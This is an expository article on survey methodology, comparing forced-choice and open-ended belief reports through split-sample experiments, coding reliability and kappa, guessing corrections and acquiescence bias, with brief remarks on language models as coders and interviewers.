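# Forced-choice and open-ended reports of belief, and how far verbal reports can be trusted

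## What is a belief report, and how do the formats differ?

A belief report is what a person says, writes or ticks when someone asks what they think. Opinion polls, psychology experiments and school examinations all depend on such reports, because nobody can observe a belief directly. But people often give one answer when they pick from a list and another when they use their own words, and researchers have studied such effects since the 1940s. The stated opinions of language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting what comes next, also shift with the format of the question.

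A standard example comes from Schuman and Presser (1981), in *Questions and answers in attitude surveys*, a book of survey experiments from the United States. Americans were asked what children most need to learn to prepare them for life. Among those who got a list of answers, 61.5% picked "to think for themselves". Among those who got no list, only 4.6% gave an answer that fitted this heading. IntroPsych's *Other Problems with Polls*, a teaching page, repeats the figures to show how much results from the two procedures can differ. It is less clear what we can infer from them about anyone's beliefs. Each respondent answered only one version, so no individual contradicted herself, and the versions differed in more than the list.

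### Three differences in one comparison

A closed question supplies the possible answers, while an open-ended question lets respondents answer in their own words. A forced choice is a closed question that does not let respondents decline or stay neutral. Comparing a forced choice with an open-ended question usually changes three things at once: whether the researcher supplies options, whether the respondent may decline, and who turns the answer into a category.

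Survey designers have long made some of these choices separately. Schuman and Presser (1977) listed open or closed questions as one decision, a middle alternative as another, and a filter for people without an opinion as yet another. (They used "forced choice" more narrowly, for the alternative to an agree-disagree statement.)

The question about children shows how to pull the features apart. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, has asked a closed version since 1986. Demo Memo's *What Should Children Learn?* (2022) gives the wording, which begins "If you had to choose", and the five answers: to think for himself or herself, to work hard, to help others when they need help, to obey, and to be well-liked or popular. In 2021, 46.7% picked the first. Suppose a researcher wrote four versions around that list:

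| Version | What the respondent sees | Options before answering? | May decline? | Who sorts the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Which of these five things matters most? Pick one." | Yes | No | The respondent |
| B | The same, plus "can't choose" | Yes | Yes | The respondent |
| C | "What matters most? Name one thing." The five headings appear afterwards, and the respondent says which of them, if any, fits her answer. | No | No | The respondent |
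| D | "What matters most? Name one thing." | No | No | A coder |

A and B differ only in whether the respondent may decline to answer. A and C differ in whether she sees the list before or after she thinks of an answer. When the list comes second, the researcher has to record her words before showing it, or she may revise them. C and D differ only in who sorts the answers. People usually report a comparison between A and an open-ended question on which the respondent may say "don't know" and a coder sorts the other answers. These two versions differ in all three features, so nobody can attribute the gap in results to any one of them.

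Permission to decline can matter even with a very short list. When ARK's *Young Life and Times Survey* (2003) offered young people two answers in 1998, 29% said it was more important that children be obedient, 64% that they think for themselves, and 8% said they could not choose or did not know. Without that last answer, the 8% would have to choose one of the other two and would be counted as believing in obedience or independence. Declining matters on open-ended questions too. Krosnick and Presser (2009), in *Question and Questionnaire Design*, cite a national survey in which open questions about political knowledge gave more valid results when interviewers discouraged "don't know", since some people know an answer but would rather not risk giving it.

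The options offered also limit what respondents can report. Pew Research Center's *Child Rearing Values Topline* (2014) records a survey in which respondents could choose up to three of twelve qualities as most important. Being responsible led with 55%, ahead of hard work at 42%, while independence got 18%. The General Social Survey's list doesn't include responsibility, and Pew's doesn't include thinking for oneself. The two surveys also differ in the number of picks, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but a quality cannot rank first on a list that omits it. Adding an "other" box mostly fails to fix this because, as Krosnick and Presser report, respondents tend to keep to the substantive choices listed.

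Free-text answers also have to be coded, or placed into categories, and the 4.6% in the opening example depends on what the coders accepted. For example, coders must decide whether "to make her own decisions" or "not to follow the crowd" counts as thinking for oneself. Because a stricter rule lowers the figure, researchers write a coding scheme, have more than one person apply it, and check that the coders agree. A closed question avoids this work by having respondents classify their own beliefs, but nobody checks their classifications. Respondents who tick the same box can hold different beliefs. The Institute for Family Studies' *What Parents Mean by "Think for Yourself"* finds that nearly all American parents want their children to think for themselves, but that they do not all mean the same thing by it.

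### Four steps from question to answer

What a respondent does between hearing a question and replying helps explain why these features change answers. The usual account, in Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski's book *The Psychology of Survey Response*, divides this work into comprehension, retrieval, judgement and response. Effortmark's *Book review* of it lists smaller operations within each step, such as linking key terms to concepts during comprehension and filling in missing details during retrieval. Tourangeau and Rasinski's earlier article, *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (1988), applies the same four steps to questions about attitudes.

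In comprehension, the respondent works out what the question is about, and a list of response options already affects this step. Uskul and Oyserman (2006) explain this effect in *Question Comprehension and Response* using the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which listeners assume that a speaker is being relevant, clear, truthful and as informative as the occasion requires. People make the same assumptions about questionnaires, so they treat the response options as clues to what the researcher means. A parent who reads "to work hard" and "to obey" learns that the question is about character. Without the list, she might think it was about reading, swimming or managing money, and sincerely answer that question instead. Response options can also broaden how people interpret a question. Krosnick and Presser suggest that people name crime less often in an open question about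 the nation's problems because they think of crime as local until an option includes it.

Retrieval is the search of memory for relevant beliefs and feelings, which Tourangeau and Rasinski treat as a kind of sampling. Respondents rarely retrieve everything they believe about an issue, and they tend to retrieve what comes to mind most easily, which may not be what matters most to them. For example, a parent who values independence of mind a great deal may fail to mention it because a quarrel about homework that morning made her think of hard work instead. A list of options works as a set of reminders. *Asking Survey Respondents about Reasons for Their Behavior*, which describes an experiment in Ethiopia, notes that reading out options encourages people to consider reasons they had not thought of.

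In judgement, the respondent forms a view from the retrieved material. Tourangeau and Rasinski borrow a description from the psychologist Norman Anderson, in which a person places each belief on a scale, gives it a weight and combines the results, for instance by averaging. Sometimes this takes little work because the respondent already remembers an overall view. A respondent given a list of five goals is meant to compare them, whereas one without a list can settle on the first goal that seems good enough. The list seems to have an advantage if people make the comparison, but Schwarz argues in *Measurement* that many do not. Someone who finds a good reason for the first option she considers may endorse it and stop, which favours early options on paper and late ones when an interviewer reads them aloud.

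In the response step, respondents fit their judgement to an allowed answer and may edit it for consistency or good appearance. A forced choice most directly affects the fitting. A parent who thinks that hard work and independence matter equally must choose one, so her answer will record a preference she does not have. A neutral option, such as "it depends" or "can't choose", would let her report the tie. An open-ended question would let her describe it, although she would have to find the words. Some scholars worry that such questions measure skill with words more than attitudes. Geer (1988), in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, tested this with American election surveys and found that almost everyone answers, and that the few who do not answer seem uninterested in the particular question. This eases the worry about people who give no answer more than the worry about those who give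 short or clumsy ones. A list of options may reduce the editing of embarrassing views, since respondents need not say such a view aloud and may take its presence on the list as a sign that it is acceptable.

Options affect all four steps. Permission to decline mainly affects the response, though it may also lead people to stop searching their memory early. Coding happens after the respondent has finished, so a coding error can make results differ between formats even when every respondent thought and felt the same under both.

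People can also skip steps. Krosnick and Presser describe "strong satisficing", in which a respondent reads the question superficially, consults no relevant memory or opinion, and picks an answer that looks reasonable. This is more likely when the question is hard, or when the respondent has little practice with the topic or low motivation. A closed question makes it easy because it supplies plausible answers, and a tick made this way looks the same as a considered one. An open-ended question gives a bored respondent less to copy, but she can still say "don't know" if she is allowed to decline.

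The four steps are an idealisation, and there is little direct evidence that people go through them in sequence. In *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) judges that the model still leads to useful research. He treats satisficing and the conversational approach as supplements that cover the motives and social pressures the model leaves out.

### Stable answers and correct answers

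Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when repeated. *Question Wording*, guidance from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), describes a reliable answer as one the respondent would give again to the same question. Validity is how far a measure captures what the researcher wants to measure.

A stable belief can produce unstable answers. People may recall different considerations from one day to the next, and Krosnick and Presser point out that those whose view lies near the border between two options are more likely to switch between them. A report can also be stable but wrong. Uskul and Oyserman describe an experiment in which more than twice as many people reported watching over two and a half hours of television a day when that figure was at the low end of the scale as when it was at the high end. The two results cannot both be right for the same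 population, yet a polling firm that used either scale every year might get almost the same figure each time and mistake that consistency for accuracy.

A question about viewing time is factual by the definition Kalton and Schuman (1982) give in *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, because each person has a correct answer that someone could in theory find out. By contrast, nobody can look up what a parent really thinks matters most for a child. Schuman (2008), in *Method and Meaning in Polls and Surveys*, argues that both open and closed questions can constrain answers and so limit validity. This is a reason not to judge one format by the other, which people usually do by treating free text as the natural and therefore truer answer. Schuman also rejects the cynical view that investigators can get any answer they wish.

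The alternative is to look beyond the answers. A belief, on a minimal understanding, is a state that guides inference and action as well as speech. A parent who believes that independence of mind matters most will tend to say so. She will also tend to conclude that a school which drills obedience is the wrong school, and to let her daughter argue back at dinner. A report is valid as a report of belief to the extent that it fits with this wider pattern, and a parent who ticks "to think for themselves" every year and acts on it in no other way has given a reliable report with little validity. (Philosophers disagree about how to describe people whose words and conduct come apart.)

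### Three explanations for a gap

When two formats give different answers, the difference may be an artefact, meaning that it comes from the method of asking and not from the belief. In the opening example, both groups of Americans may have valued independence of mind equally, but those without a list may have read the question differently, thought of something else first, or used words that a coder put in a different category.

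The gap could instead be a dissociation, meaning that the two reports draw on different states or processes in the respondent. Perhaps a parent chooses thinking for oneself from a list because she recognises it as an ideal she accepts, while her unprompted answer comes from the concerns that guide her daily dealings with her child. Each answer would then be accurate about something, and better wording would not make the two agree.

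Alternatively, the respondent may have had no settled belief before the question. Schwarz holds that people can rarely retrieve a ready-made opinion and usually form one on the spot from whatever information is accessible. Tourangeau and Rasinski add that people who know and care little about an issue may build an attitude from superficial cues in the situation. IntroPsych describes a study by George Bishop in which about a third of respondents gave an opinion on repealing a law that did not exist. Raising children is a more familiar subject, so most adults probably have some views on it, but far fewer will ever have ranked those views, as the question requires them to do.

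These explanations predict different results. If the difference between formats is an artefact, it should shrink when the researcher equalises the features that produced it. If it is a dissociation, it should remain, and each report should predict a different part of what the person does. If the person had no prior belief, answers should swing with small changes in the cues and predict little else. Real cases may combine these explanations, and Schwarz warns that differences between age groups may reflect such unknown mixtures. Asking can also change what a person believes. Tourangeau and Rasinski note that the context of a question sometimes produces a lasting change of attitude, for instance when it leads someone to apply a norm whose relevance had not occurred to them. A father who first considers independence as a goal because he saw it on a list may still believe in it long after the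 interview.

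## How much do survey answers change when the options are removed?

Removing the options from a survey question can change the share of people who give a particular answer by 20 or even 40 percentage points. Researchers measure this with split-sample experiments, in which they randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question and compare the results. The groups differ only by chance, so a large gap in their answers must come from the versions. Schuman and Presser's data archive *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980* covers more than 200 experiments in 34 surveys, on open questions and other features of question design.

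### Jobs, elections and the internet

One of Schuman and Presser's experiments asked Americans what they would most prefer in a job. Some answered in their own words, while others chose from a card with five answers. Kalton and Schuman report the results in their review:

| Answer | Chosen from the card | Volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| Important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment (coded as "stimulating work" when volunteered) | 59.1% | 21.3% |
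| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| High income | 12.4% | Almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | Almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | Somewhat lower |
| Satisfaction, liking the job | Not on the card | 17.0% |
| Pleasant or enjoyable work | Not on the card | 15.4% |
| Work conditions | Not on the card | 14.9% |

When people answered without seeing the card, nearly 60% of their answers fitted none of its five headings. But only about 1% of the people who saw the card gave an answer that wasn't on it.

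To test whether a poor list of options explained the gap between open and closed answers, Schuman and Presser built a new list from the answers people had volunteered and ran the experiment twice more. The new categories still covered only 58% of the open answers, and the open and closed versions still gave different shares for the categories they had in common. A much longer list might have narrowed the gap.

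The format also changed how groups compared with each other. Men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement from the card, but no such difference appeared in the open answers. In the two later experiments, people with more education were less likely to choose job security from the list, while the open answers showed no clear relationship with education. These results conflict with the assumption that the format affects all groups equally, so that its effect cancels out when they are compared. Schuman and Presser call this assumption "form-resistant correlation". Survey analysts often rely on it when they distrust the exact percentages on opinion questions and compare groups instead.

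Pew Research Center's *High Marks for the Campaign, a High Bar for Obama* describes telephone interviews with 1,500 voters in the days after the 2008 US presidential election. The interviewers asked which one issue had mattered most to them. According to Pew Research Center's *Questionnaire design*, 58% of those who heard a list of five issues chose the economy, but only 35% of those who heard no list named it. If half of the voters got each version, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about five points, so this 23-point gap is far too large to be luck. Voters who heard the list could still name something else, but only 8% did, while 43% of those who heard no list gave an answer that was not among the five.

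If we exclude everyone who named an unlisted issue, the economy gets 63% in the closed version (58 out of 92) and 61% in the open version (35 out of 57). This treats everyone else as having named a listed issue, although a few probably gave no answer. When given the list, people who would otherwise have named something else seem to have divided among the five issues in roughly the same proportions as everyone else. An analyst comparing the economy with the other listed issues would have reached the same conclusion from either version.

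The results of the jobs experiment are less clear-cut. Among answers that fitted the five original headings, accomplishment had a similar share in both versions, about 60% in the closed one and roughly half in the open one. But advancement got about 17% in the closed version and only about 4% in the open one. Something about advancement in particular made people unlikely to mention it, even though many chose it when it was listed.

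The gap also appears when people type their answers. A large web survey in 2001 asked what critical problem the internet was facing, using one open version and two closed ones. The listed answers generally got higher percentages in the closed versions, but their ranking did not differ significantly. The open version drew much more diverse answers. It also drew more blanks and more replies that did not answer the question, perhaps because no interviewer was there to explain what kind of answer the researchers wanted.

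### Why a list changes answers

A list reminds people of things they would not have thought of. In a 1987 study, Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked about the most important problem facing the country and listed only problems that people rarely volunteer. Respondents were free to name a different problem, but a majority chose one from the list. A pollster who saw only these results would have badly misjudged what was on people's minds. Schuman and Scott also asked about the most important events since 1930. Few people named the invention of the computer without a list, but many chose it from one. Here the open question seems more misleading, because "event" suggests wars and assassinations. Someone who believes that computers changed the world more than any war may still not think of them as an answer.

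A more specific option can be a stronger reminder, even when both questions are closed. In January 2002 Pew Research Center asked half of a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic policy or foreign policy, and 34% chose foreign policy. When the second option was "the war on terrorism" instead, 52% chose it. Fighting terrorism was a large part of foreign policy at the time, so most people who thought it mattered more than domestic policy had a reason to choose foreign policy too. Many of them apparently did not think of terrorism when they heard the broader term.

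The computer example involves a second mechanism, since a list also tells people what counts as an answer. This may explain the odd result for advancement. Someone who hears "What would you most prefer in a job?" may take the question to be about the job itself, and so mention the work, the colleagues or the hours but not promotion, which would move her to a different job. Once she sees "chances for advancement" on a card, she knows that the researcher is also interested in where the job leads. If this is right, telling people in the open question that future prospects count should raise the figure well above 1.8%, even without listing any other answers.

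Closed questions also make it hard to notice that an option is missing. A researcher who ran only the closed version of Pew's question would have had little reason to suspect how many voters cared most about an unlisted issue.

Researchers can reduce this problem by letting respondents add to the list. In *Wiki surveys*, Salganik describes a project with the New York City Mayor's Office that started with 25 ideas for making the city greener. Respondents saw two ideas at a time and chose the better one, or said they couldn't decide. They could also add their own ideas, which the Office checked before showing them to others. Over about four months, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses and proposed 464 ideas. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from respondents.

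A survey with only the original 25 ideas would have missed most of the ideas that people liked best. But this doesn't show that the public had better ideas than the Office. If the Office approved even half of the 464 proposals, participants supplied about 90% of the ideas in the pool, and we would expect them to supply about nine of the top ten by chance.

Without a list of options, people depend more on what comes to mind first. Researchers call ideas that come to mind easily salient, and salience can change faster than beliefs do. Gallup, which has long asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, describes how health care rose in the rankings in 1993 and 1994 while President Clinton's reform plan was in the news, then fell once the news moved on. The seriousness of the problem presumably didn't change that quickly. Questionnaires can also make ideas salient. Pew Research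 Center puts its open questions near the beginning because respondents are much more likely to mention ideas they have just met in a related closed question. Answers to an open question late in a survey may therefore be influenced by the options listed in earlier questions.

People also leave out things that seem too obvious to mention. Someone describing her ideal job in conversation, for example, may not say that it should pay well. This could plausibly affect answers to open questions in general, but the experiment on jobs gives little evidence of it, since almost the same share of people named income with the card as without it.

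Another mechanism is satisficing, a term Jon Krosnick applied to surveys in 1991. If many tired respondents take the first acceptable option from a list, the order of the options should matter, but it usually matters only a little. Kalton and Schuman report that people slightly favour the first option when they read the list themselves. When interviewers read the options aloud in tests of four simple questions, the first option gained about two percentage points. Older experiments with spoken lists sometimes found an advantage for the last option and sometimes found almost none.

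An effect of this size cannot explain the 38-point gap on accomplishment. Satisficing could still matter more on hard questions. Tests for order effects would also miss respondents who pick the option that sounds most respectable, wherever it appears on the list. "The work is important and gives a feeling of accomplishment" probably sounds more respectable than "short hours, lots of free time".

People also satisfice on open questions, by mentioning one or two things and stopping. Charles Cannell and his colleagues tested ways to prevent this in health interviews. They asked respondents to think carefully, had interviewers comment on how well respondents were doing, and got respondents to sign a promise to answer accurately and completely. Together these steps raised the average number of items in answers to open questions by about a fifth, so respondents evidently knew more than they would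 otherwise have said. People also reported more health problems when interviewers lengthened the question with two sentences that contained no new information, possibly because this gave them more time to think.

### Do people volunteer what matters to them?

Supporters of open questions have long claimed that people volunteer what they care about, whereas a list of options records their reactions to the researcher's ideas. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, tested this in an experiment and found that open comments, on balance, reflect respondents' important concerns. He had earlier found that almost everyone answers such questions. Together, these findings are good evidence against dismissing free-text answers as meaningless.

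Even if the concerns people mention in open answers are important to them, the ones they leave out may be important too. If everyone had five important concerns and mentioned one, every comment would reflect an important concern, but each person would have left out four. The 1.8% figure for advancement is therefore weak evidence that the other 98.2% don't care about promotion.

The answers people volunteer also depend on how the question is worded. Americans seldom mention the environment when pollsters ask for the most important problem facing the country today, but *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) found more concern about global warming and the environment with a new version of the question. The usual wording asks about this country and about today, so a person who thinks climate change is the greatest danger of the century may still name a different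 problem.

Another test is whether people's free comments predict what they do. *Some Methodological Uses of Responses to Open Questions and Other Verbatim Comments* (Singer and Couper, 2017) describes records of what American households said when interviewers asked them to take part in a national health survey. Of the households that said they were too busy, only 10.3% ended as final refusals. Of those that said they were not interested or didn't want to be bothered, 34.1% never took part. The comments therefore helped predict what people would do, but "too busy" was often not a firm reason, since 72.8% of the households that gave it never refused.

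Results from Germany's 2013 election are more mixed. Before the election, interviewers asked people who did not plan to vote what their most important reason was. Afterward, they asked people who had not voted a similar question. If the stated reasons were real, people who cited lack of interest should also have reported little interest in politics on a separate closed question. Of four comparisons of this kind, all came out as expected after the election, but only one did before it. People may find it harder to explain something they expect to do than something they have done, and may instead give a reason that sounds acceptable. The groups were fairly small, however, with 198 people answering before the election and 250 after it.

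Free text seems to have the clearest advantage when people have mixed feelings. Chang, Ferguson and colleagues found more complexity, ambivalence and negativity in Americans' open answers about international trade than other researchers had inferred from well-known closed questions. In an open answer, someone who thinks trade made her clothes cheaper but also closed the factory where her brother worked can say both.

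Kalton and Schuman mention indirect evidence from Schuman and Presser that when an open question and a closed question with a well-made list of options disagree, the closed one sometimes classifies people more accurately and better describes how their answers relate to their backgrounds. The job security result may be an example, since people with less education generally face a higher risk of losing their jobs and might be expected to value security more, and only the closed version showed this. But this reasoning assumes that we already know how education and attitudes to work should be related. Kalton and Schuman point out that when theory and data disagree in social science, there is usually as much reason to doubt the theory as the question.

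### How coding changes the percentages

Salganik argues that closed questions dominate because open answers are expensive and difficult to code, not because researchers showed that closed questions measure opinion better. The choice of categories affects how much answers differ between the two formats.

The size of the gap between open and closed answers depends on many small coding decisions. In the experiment on jobs, coders put 21.3% of the open answers under "stimulating work", 17.0% under satisfaction or liking the job, and 15.4% under pleasant or enjoyable work. If each answer got one code, a researcher who merged the first two categories would report 38.3%, and one who merged all three would report 53.7%, close to the 59.1% who chose accomplishment from the card. I wouldn't merge all three, because a job can be pleasant without giving a feeling of accomplishment. But an answer such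 as "work I find satisfying" could reasonably go in either of the first two categories.

The simplest way to measure agreement between two coders is the percentage of answers that they sort alike, but they will agree on some answers by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders read 100 answers and decide whether each belongs under "accomplishment":

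| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First coder: yes** | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| **First coder: no** | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 85 of the 100 answers, so observed agreement is 0.85. The first coder says yes 25% of the time and the second 30% of the time. If they decided independently, both would say yes on 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 of the answers and both would say no on 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525. Chance agreement is therefore 0.60, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63.

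Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare answers. Suppose each coder puts 10 of the 100 answers under "promotion", but only two of these are the same. The coders agree on 84 answers, the two they both put there and the 82 that neither did. Chance agreement is 0.82, so kappa is only 0.11. Despite 84% raw agreement, the coders barely agree on what counts as promotion.

Kappa measures reliability. If both coders misread the scheme in the same way, they can get a high kappa and still be wrong. Kappa also doesn't show how errors affect the reported share, which depends on two rates. One is the proportion of genuine answers that the coder catches, and the other is the proportion of unrelated answers that she wrongly includes:

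reported share = (true share × proportion caught) + ((1 − true share) × proportion wrongly included)

If a coder catches 90% of the genuine answers and wrongly includes 10% of the others, she will report 18% + 8% = 26% when the true share is 20%. If the true share is 60%, she will report 58%. But if the true share is 2%, she will report almost 12%, because 98% of the answers are unrelated and she includes a tenth of them by mistake.

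Coding error could explain some of these gaps more easily than others. If 17.2% of the people without a card had really talked about advancement, the coders would have had to miss about nine out of ten of them to record only 1.8%, even if they never put another answer in that category by mistake. That seems very unlikely, because promotion is an easy topic to recognise. But much of the gap on accomplishment could come from how the coders divided answers between that category and its neighbours, which are very close in meaning.

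Language models now make coding much cheaper, but the same two rates still determine how far the results can be trusted. A single accuracy figure can hide a serious failure. If 2% of people mention promotion and a model never uses that category, it is right about promotion 98% of the time, but its kappa with a perfect coder is zero. Having people code a random sample of the answers without seeing the model's codes is a better check than running the model twice, since the model may repeat its mistakes. Researchers can then work out both rates for each category and correct the reported share by subtracting the proportion wrongly included and dividing by the difference between the two rates. In the earlier example, (26% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) gives the true 20%. The correction is only as good as the human coding, and the rates may not carry over to another question or another group of people.

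### Asking a follow-up question

A follow-up question can clarify some answers that better coding cannot. If someone says she wants "a good job", no coding scheme can show what she means. In 1966 Schuman proposed asking open follow-up questions to a random subset of the people who had answered a closed one. Singer and Couper explain that this limits the cost of recording and coding, and that the results still apply to the whole sample because the subset is random. Researchers increasingly use the web version, called web probing, to evaluate survey questions, according to Neuert, Meitinger and Behr in *Open-ended versus Closed Probes*.

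Asking people for their reasons can reveal misunderstandings that a closed answer would hide. Singer and Couper asked people whether researchers could use data about how they had filled in a web survey, such as records the software makes automatically, and explained that they never tracked anyone's browsing. When asked for their reasons, many people still said they feared that someone would tamper with their computers. On its own, a "no" would have looked like a considered view about the use of data, when it was partly an objection to something Singer and Couper had no plans to do.

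A language model can act as the interviewer and fit each follow-up to what the person has just said, which reduces the need to limit follow-ups to a subset. But it may supply the answer. If it replies to "a good job" with "Do you mean one that gives you a sense of accomplishment?", it has turned an open question into a closed one with a single option, and many people will say yes. The researcher should therefore save and code the first answer separately. She can also give a random half of the respondents a fixed follow-up, such as "What makes a job good for you?". If accomplishment comes up far more often with the model's questions than with the fixed one, she should read the transcripts to see who mentioned it first.

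## Does endorsing a statement show belief in it?

In the late 1970s, George Bishop and his colleagues asked people around Cincinnati whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law that did not exist. A third gave an opinion when the question did not mention the option of having none. When interviewers first asked people whether they had an opinion, fewer than one in ten gave one.

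Interest in politics makes people more likely to give opinions on invented issues, while knowledge of politics makes them less likely. Respondents seem to work out what the law is probably about and then judge that, often along party lines, rather than answer at random. Someone who distrusts the government might want to repeal anything called a Public Affairs Act, and her answer would show that distrust even though she had no belief about the law.

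It's harder to interpret opinions about real things that people know little about. The New Republic's *A Good Example Of Rational Ignorance* describes a poll in which most Americans said whether they viewed each Supreme Court justice favourably or unfavourably, although only 12% could name Ruth Bader Ginsburg and only 3% could name Stephen Breyer. Some of these views were probably as empty as those on the invented act. But people who can't recall Ginsburg's name may still recognise it and remember what they thought of her. Researchers need a way to separate recognition from guessing to tell how many people do.

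### Guessing and knowing

Suppose that 20% of people know the answer to a question with four options, and the other 80% guess evenly. A quarter of the guessers will be right, which adds another 20%, so 40% will answer correctly. With two options, 60% would. The standard correction reverses this calculation:

share who know = (share correct − 1/options) / (1 − 1/options)

In the example with four options, (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 gives back the true 20%.

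The correction assumes that people who don't know the answer are equally likely to pick each option, which is often false. Graham (2023), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, asked Americans whether the federal government spends least on foreign aid, Medicare, national defence or Social Security. The answer is foreign aid, and 28.4% got it right. The correction implies that under 5% knew. If that were true and everyone else guessed evenly each time, only about 37% of those who were right at first would be right again in a second survey. When they were asked again one to three weeks later, 65% were right, so about 18% of the whole sample answered correctly twice. Some of them may have made the same educated guess twice, but the correction's estimate still seems far too low. The correction fails because many people had a reason to prefer a wrong answer. Of those who were wrong at first, almost half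 gave the same wrong answer again, about twice as many as even guessing would produce.

Open-ended questions largely avoid lucky guesses, but coders must decide which answers count as correct. The American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, used to ask what job William Rehnquist held. He was chief justice, and coders marked "Supreme Court justice" as incorrect. *Knowing the Supreme Court?* (Gibson and Caldeira 2009) argues that such measures seriously understate what Americans know about the Court. "Supreme Court justice" is true of Rehnquist, and a person who gives that answer knows more than one who thinks he was a senator.

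The dispute is partly about which facts matter. Gibson (2009), in *What Difference Does it Make Whether Ordinary People are Informed About Judicial Affairs?*, compares politics to baseball, where knowing that three strikes make an out is more useful than knowing who is on first base. This seems right if we want to know whether citizens can follow an argument about the Court's powers, but it would be a poor reason to give someone credit on a question about who the chief justice is.

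Other researchers suspected that people also say "don't know" when they do know something. Robert Luskin and John Bullock tested this in 2011 by randomly varying whether survey questions encouraged or discouraged that answer. Discouraging it produced many more correct answers to closed questions, but the increase was mostly about what lucky guesses would add. (If 40 people say "don't know" to a four-option question and the interviewer makes them all choose, we should expect ten correct answers even if none of them knows anything.) On open questions the gain was real but small. That small gain is compatible with Krosnick and Presser's example of open questions that became more valid when interviewers discouraged "don't know".

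*Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option* (2021) replicated the finding on two online platforms but not on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers there did hide knowledge, apparently because they had learned from attention checks and other quality controls to avoid errors. So people who answer "don't know" usually don't know, unless they have learned that they may be penalized for a wrong answer.

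Gibson and Caldeira could still be right about Rehnquist. They objected to how coders scored the answers people gave, whereas Luskin and Bullock's main experiment was about people who gave no answer. Coders can be too strict even if almost everyone who says "don't know" is ignorant.

When more people answer "don't know" to a survey question, the people who do answer it tend to be less confident. *“We Don’t Know” Means “They’re Not Sure”* (2021) compared 161 survey questions and found that the share of "don't know" responses explained about half of the variation in average confidence among those who answered. If 40% of a sample say they don't know, many of the other 60% are probably unsure of their answers.

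### Agreeing with a statement and with its opposite

Surveys about rumours and conspiracy theories usually ask respondents whether they agree with a claim or think it is true. This invites acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, measured it with 53 questions in six surveys in the United States and China. They wrote a negated version of each question and randomly assigned respondents to one version or the other. Without acquiescence, the share of respondents who reject "Pope Francis did not endorse Donald Trump" should match the share who accept "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump".

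On 52 of the 53 questions, more people endorsed the original claim by agreeing with it than by rejecting its opposite. Some of the gaps were very large:

| Claim | Agreed with the claim | Rejected its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| The FBI director told Congress about new Clinton emails in October 2016 | 64% | 22% |
| Trump refused to say in a debate whether he would concede if he lost | 53% | 32% |
| Presidential candidates should accept narrow defeats | 80% | 52% |
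| People sometimes need to be a little violent to make sure votes are counted correctly | 24% | 12% |

The claims about the FBI director and the debate are true, so acquiescence can make people look well informed as well as misinformed. Awkward negations could explain some of the gaps, though Hill and Roberts found, if anything, slightly more acquiescence on the 35 questions where the negation was unambiguous.

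Acquiescence especially distorts estimates of rare beliefs. If 2% of people believe an outlandish claim and another 10% agree with it because they have no idea whether it's true, five out of six people who agree don't believe it. Acquiescence also distorts comparisons between groups. It was more common among very conservative and very liberal people than among moderates, and more common when a claim suited people's politics. For a set of widely reported fake headlines, the relationship between people's politics and their beliefs was 45% weaker with the negated questions.

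Hill and Roberts propose a correction that amounts to averaging the two versions. For the FBI claim this gives (64% + 22%) / 2, or 43%, and the distance from that average to either figure, 21 points, is the estimated bias. The method assumes that acquiescence pushes answers equally far in both directions. But the observed figures would be the same if 22% really believed the claim, 42% had no idea and said "true" to anything, and 36% didn't accept it. The corrected estimate would then be almost twice the share of real believers, because it counts half of the people who have no idea as believing the claim. The average is a reasonable estimate of which way people lean, but the lower figure is also useful for counting believers, and Hill and Roberts recommend reporting the two versions separately.

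Another solution is to stop asking people whether they agree with a statement. In 2019 Scott Clifford, Yongkwang Kim and Brian Sullivan proposed a format in which respondents choose between a conspiratorial explanation of an event and a conventional one. For example, respondents might read that President Biden has made few public appearances, then choose whether it is more likely that he is hiding dementia or that he wants the media to focus on his policies. They can also say they are unsure. Fewer people endorse conspiracies in this format. Because it has no "agree" option, a habit of agreeing can't favour either explanation.

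However, the result now depends on the alternative the researcher writes. A weak conventional explanation will lead people to choose the conspiracy, and someone who thinks Biden just dislikes giving speeches can only answer "unsure". Researchers could check how much this matters by pairing the same conspiracy with two or three different conventional explanations.

The choice format may also be less likely to spread conspiracy beliefs. Clifford and Sullivan (2023), in *Do Survey Questions Spread Conspiracy Beliefs?*, asked Mechanical Turk workers about conspiracy theories up to four times in about a week. Each person saw some theories in every survey, some only in the first and last, and some only in the last. In the agree-disagree format, a single earlier exposure to a theory raised endorsement a week later by 3.2 percentage points, from a baseline of about 21%. In the choice format, earlier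 exposure had no clear effect on endorsement, but it made people less likely to be unsure and more likely to pick the conventional explanation. People seem to have learned whatever explanations the survey gave them.

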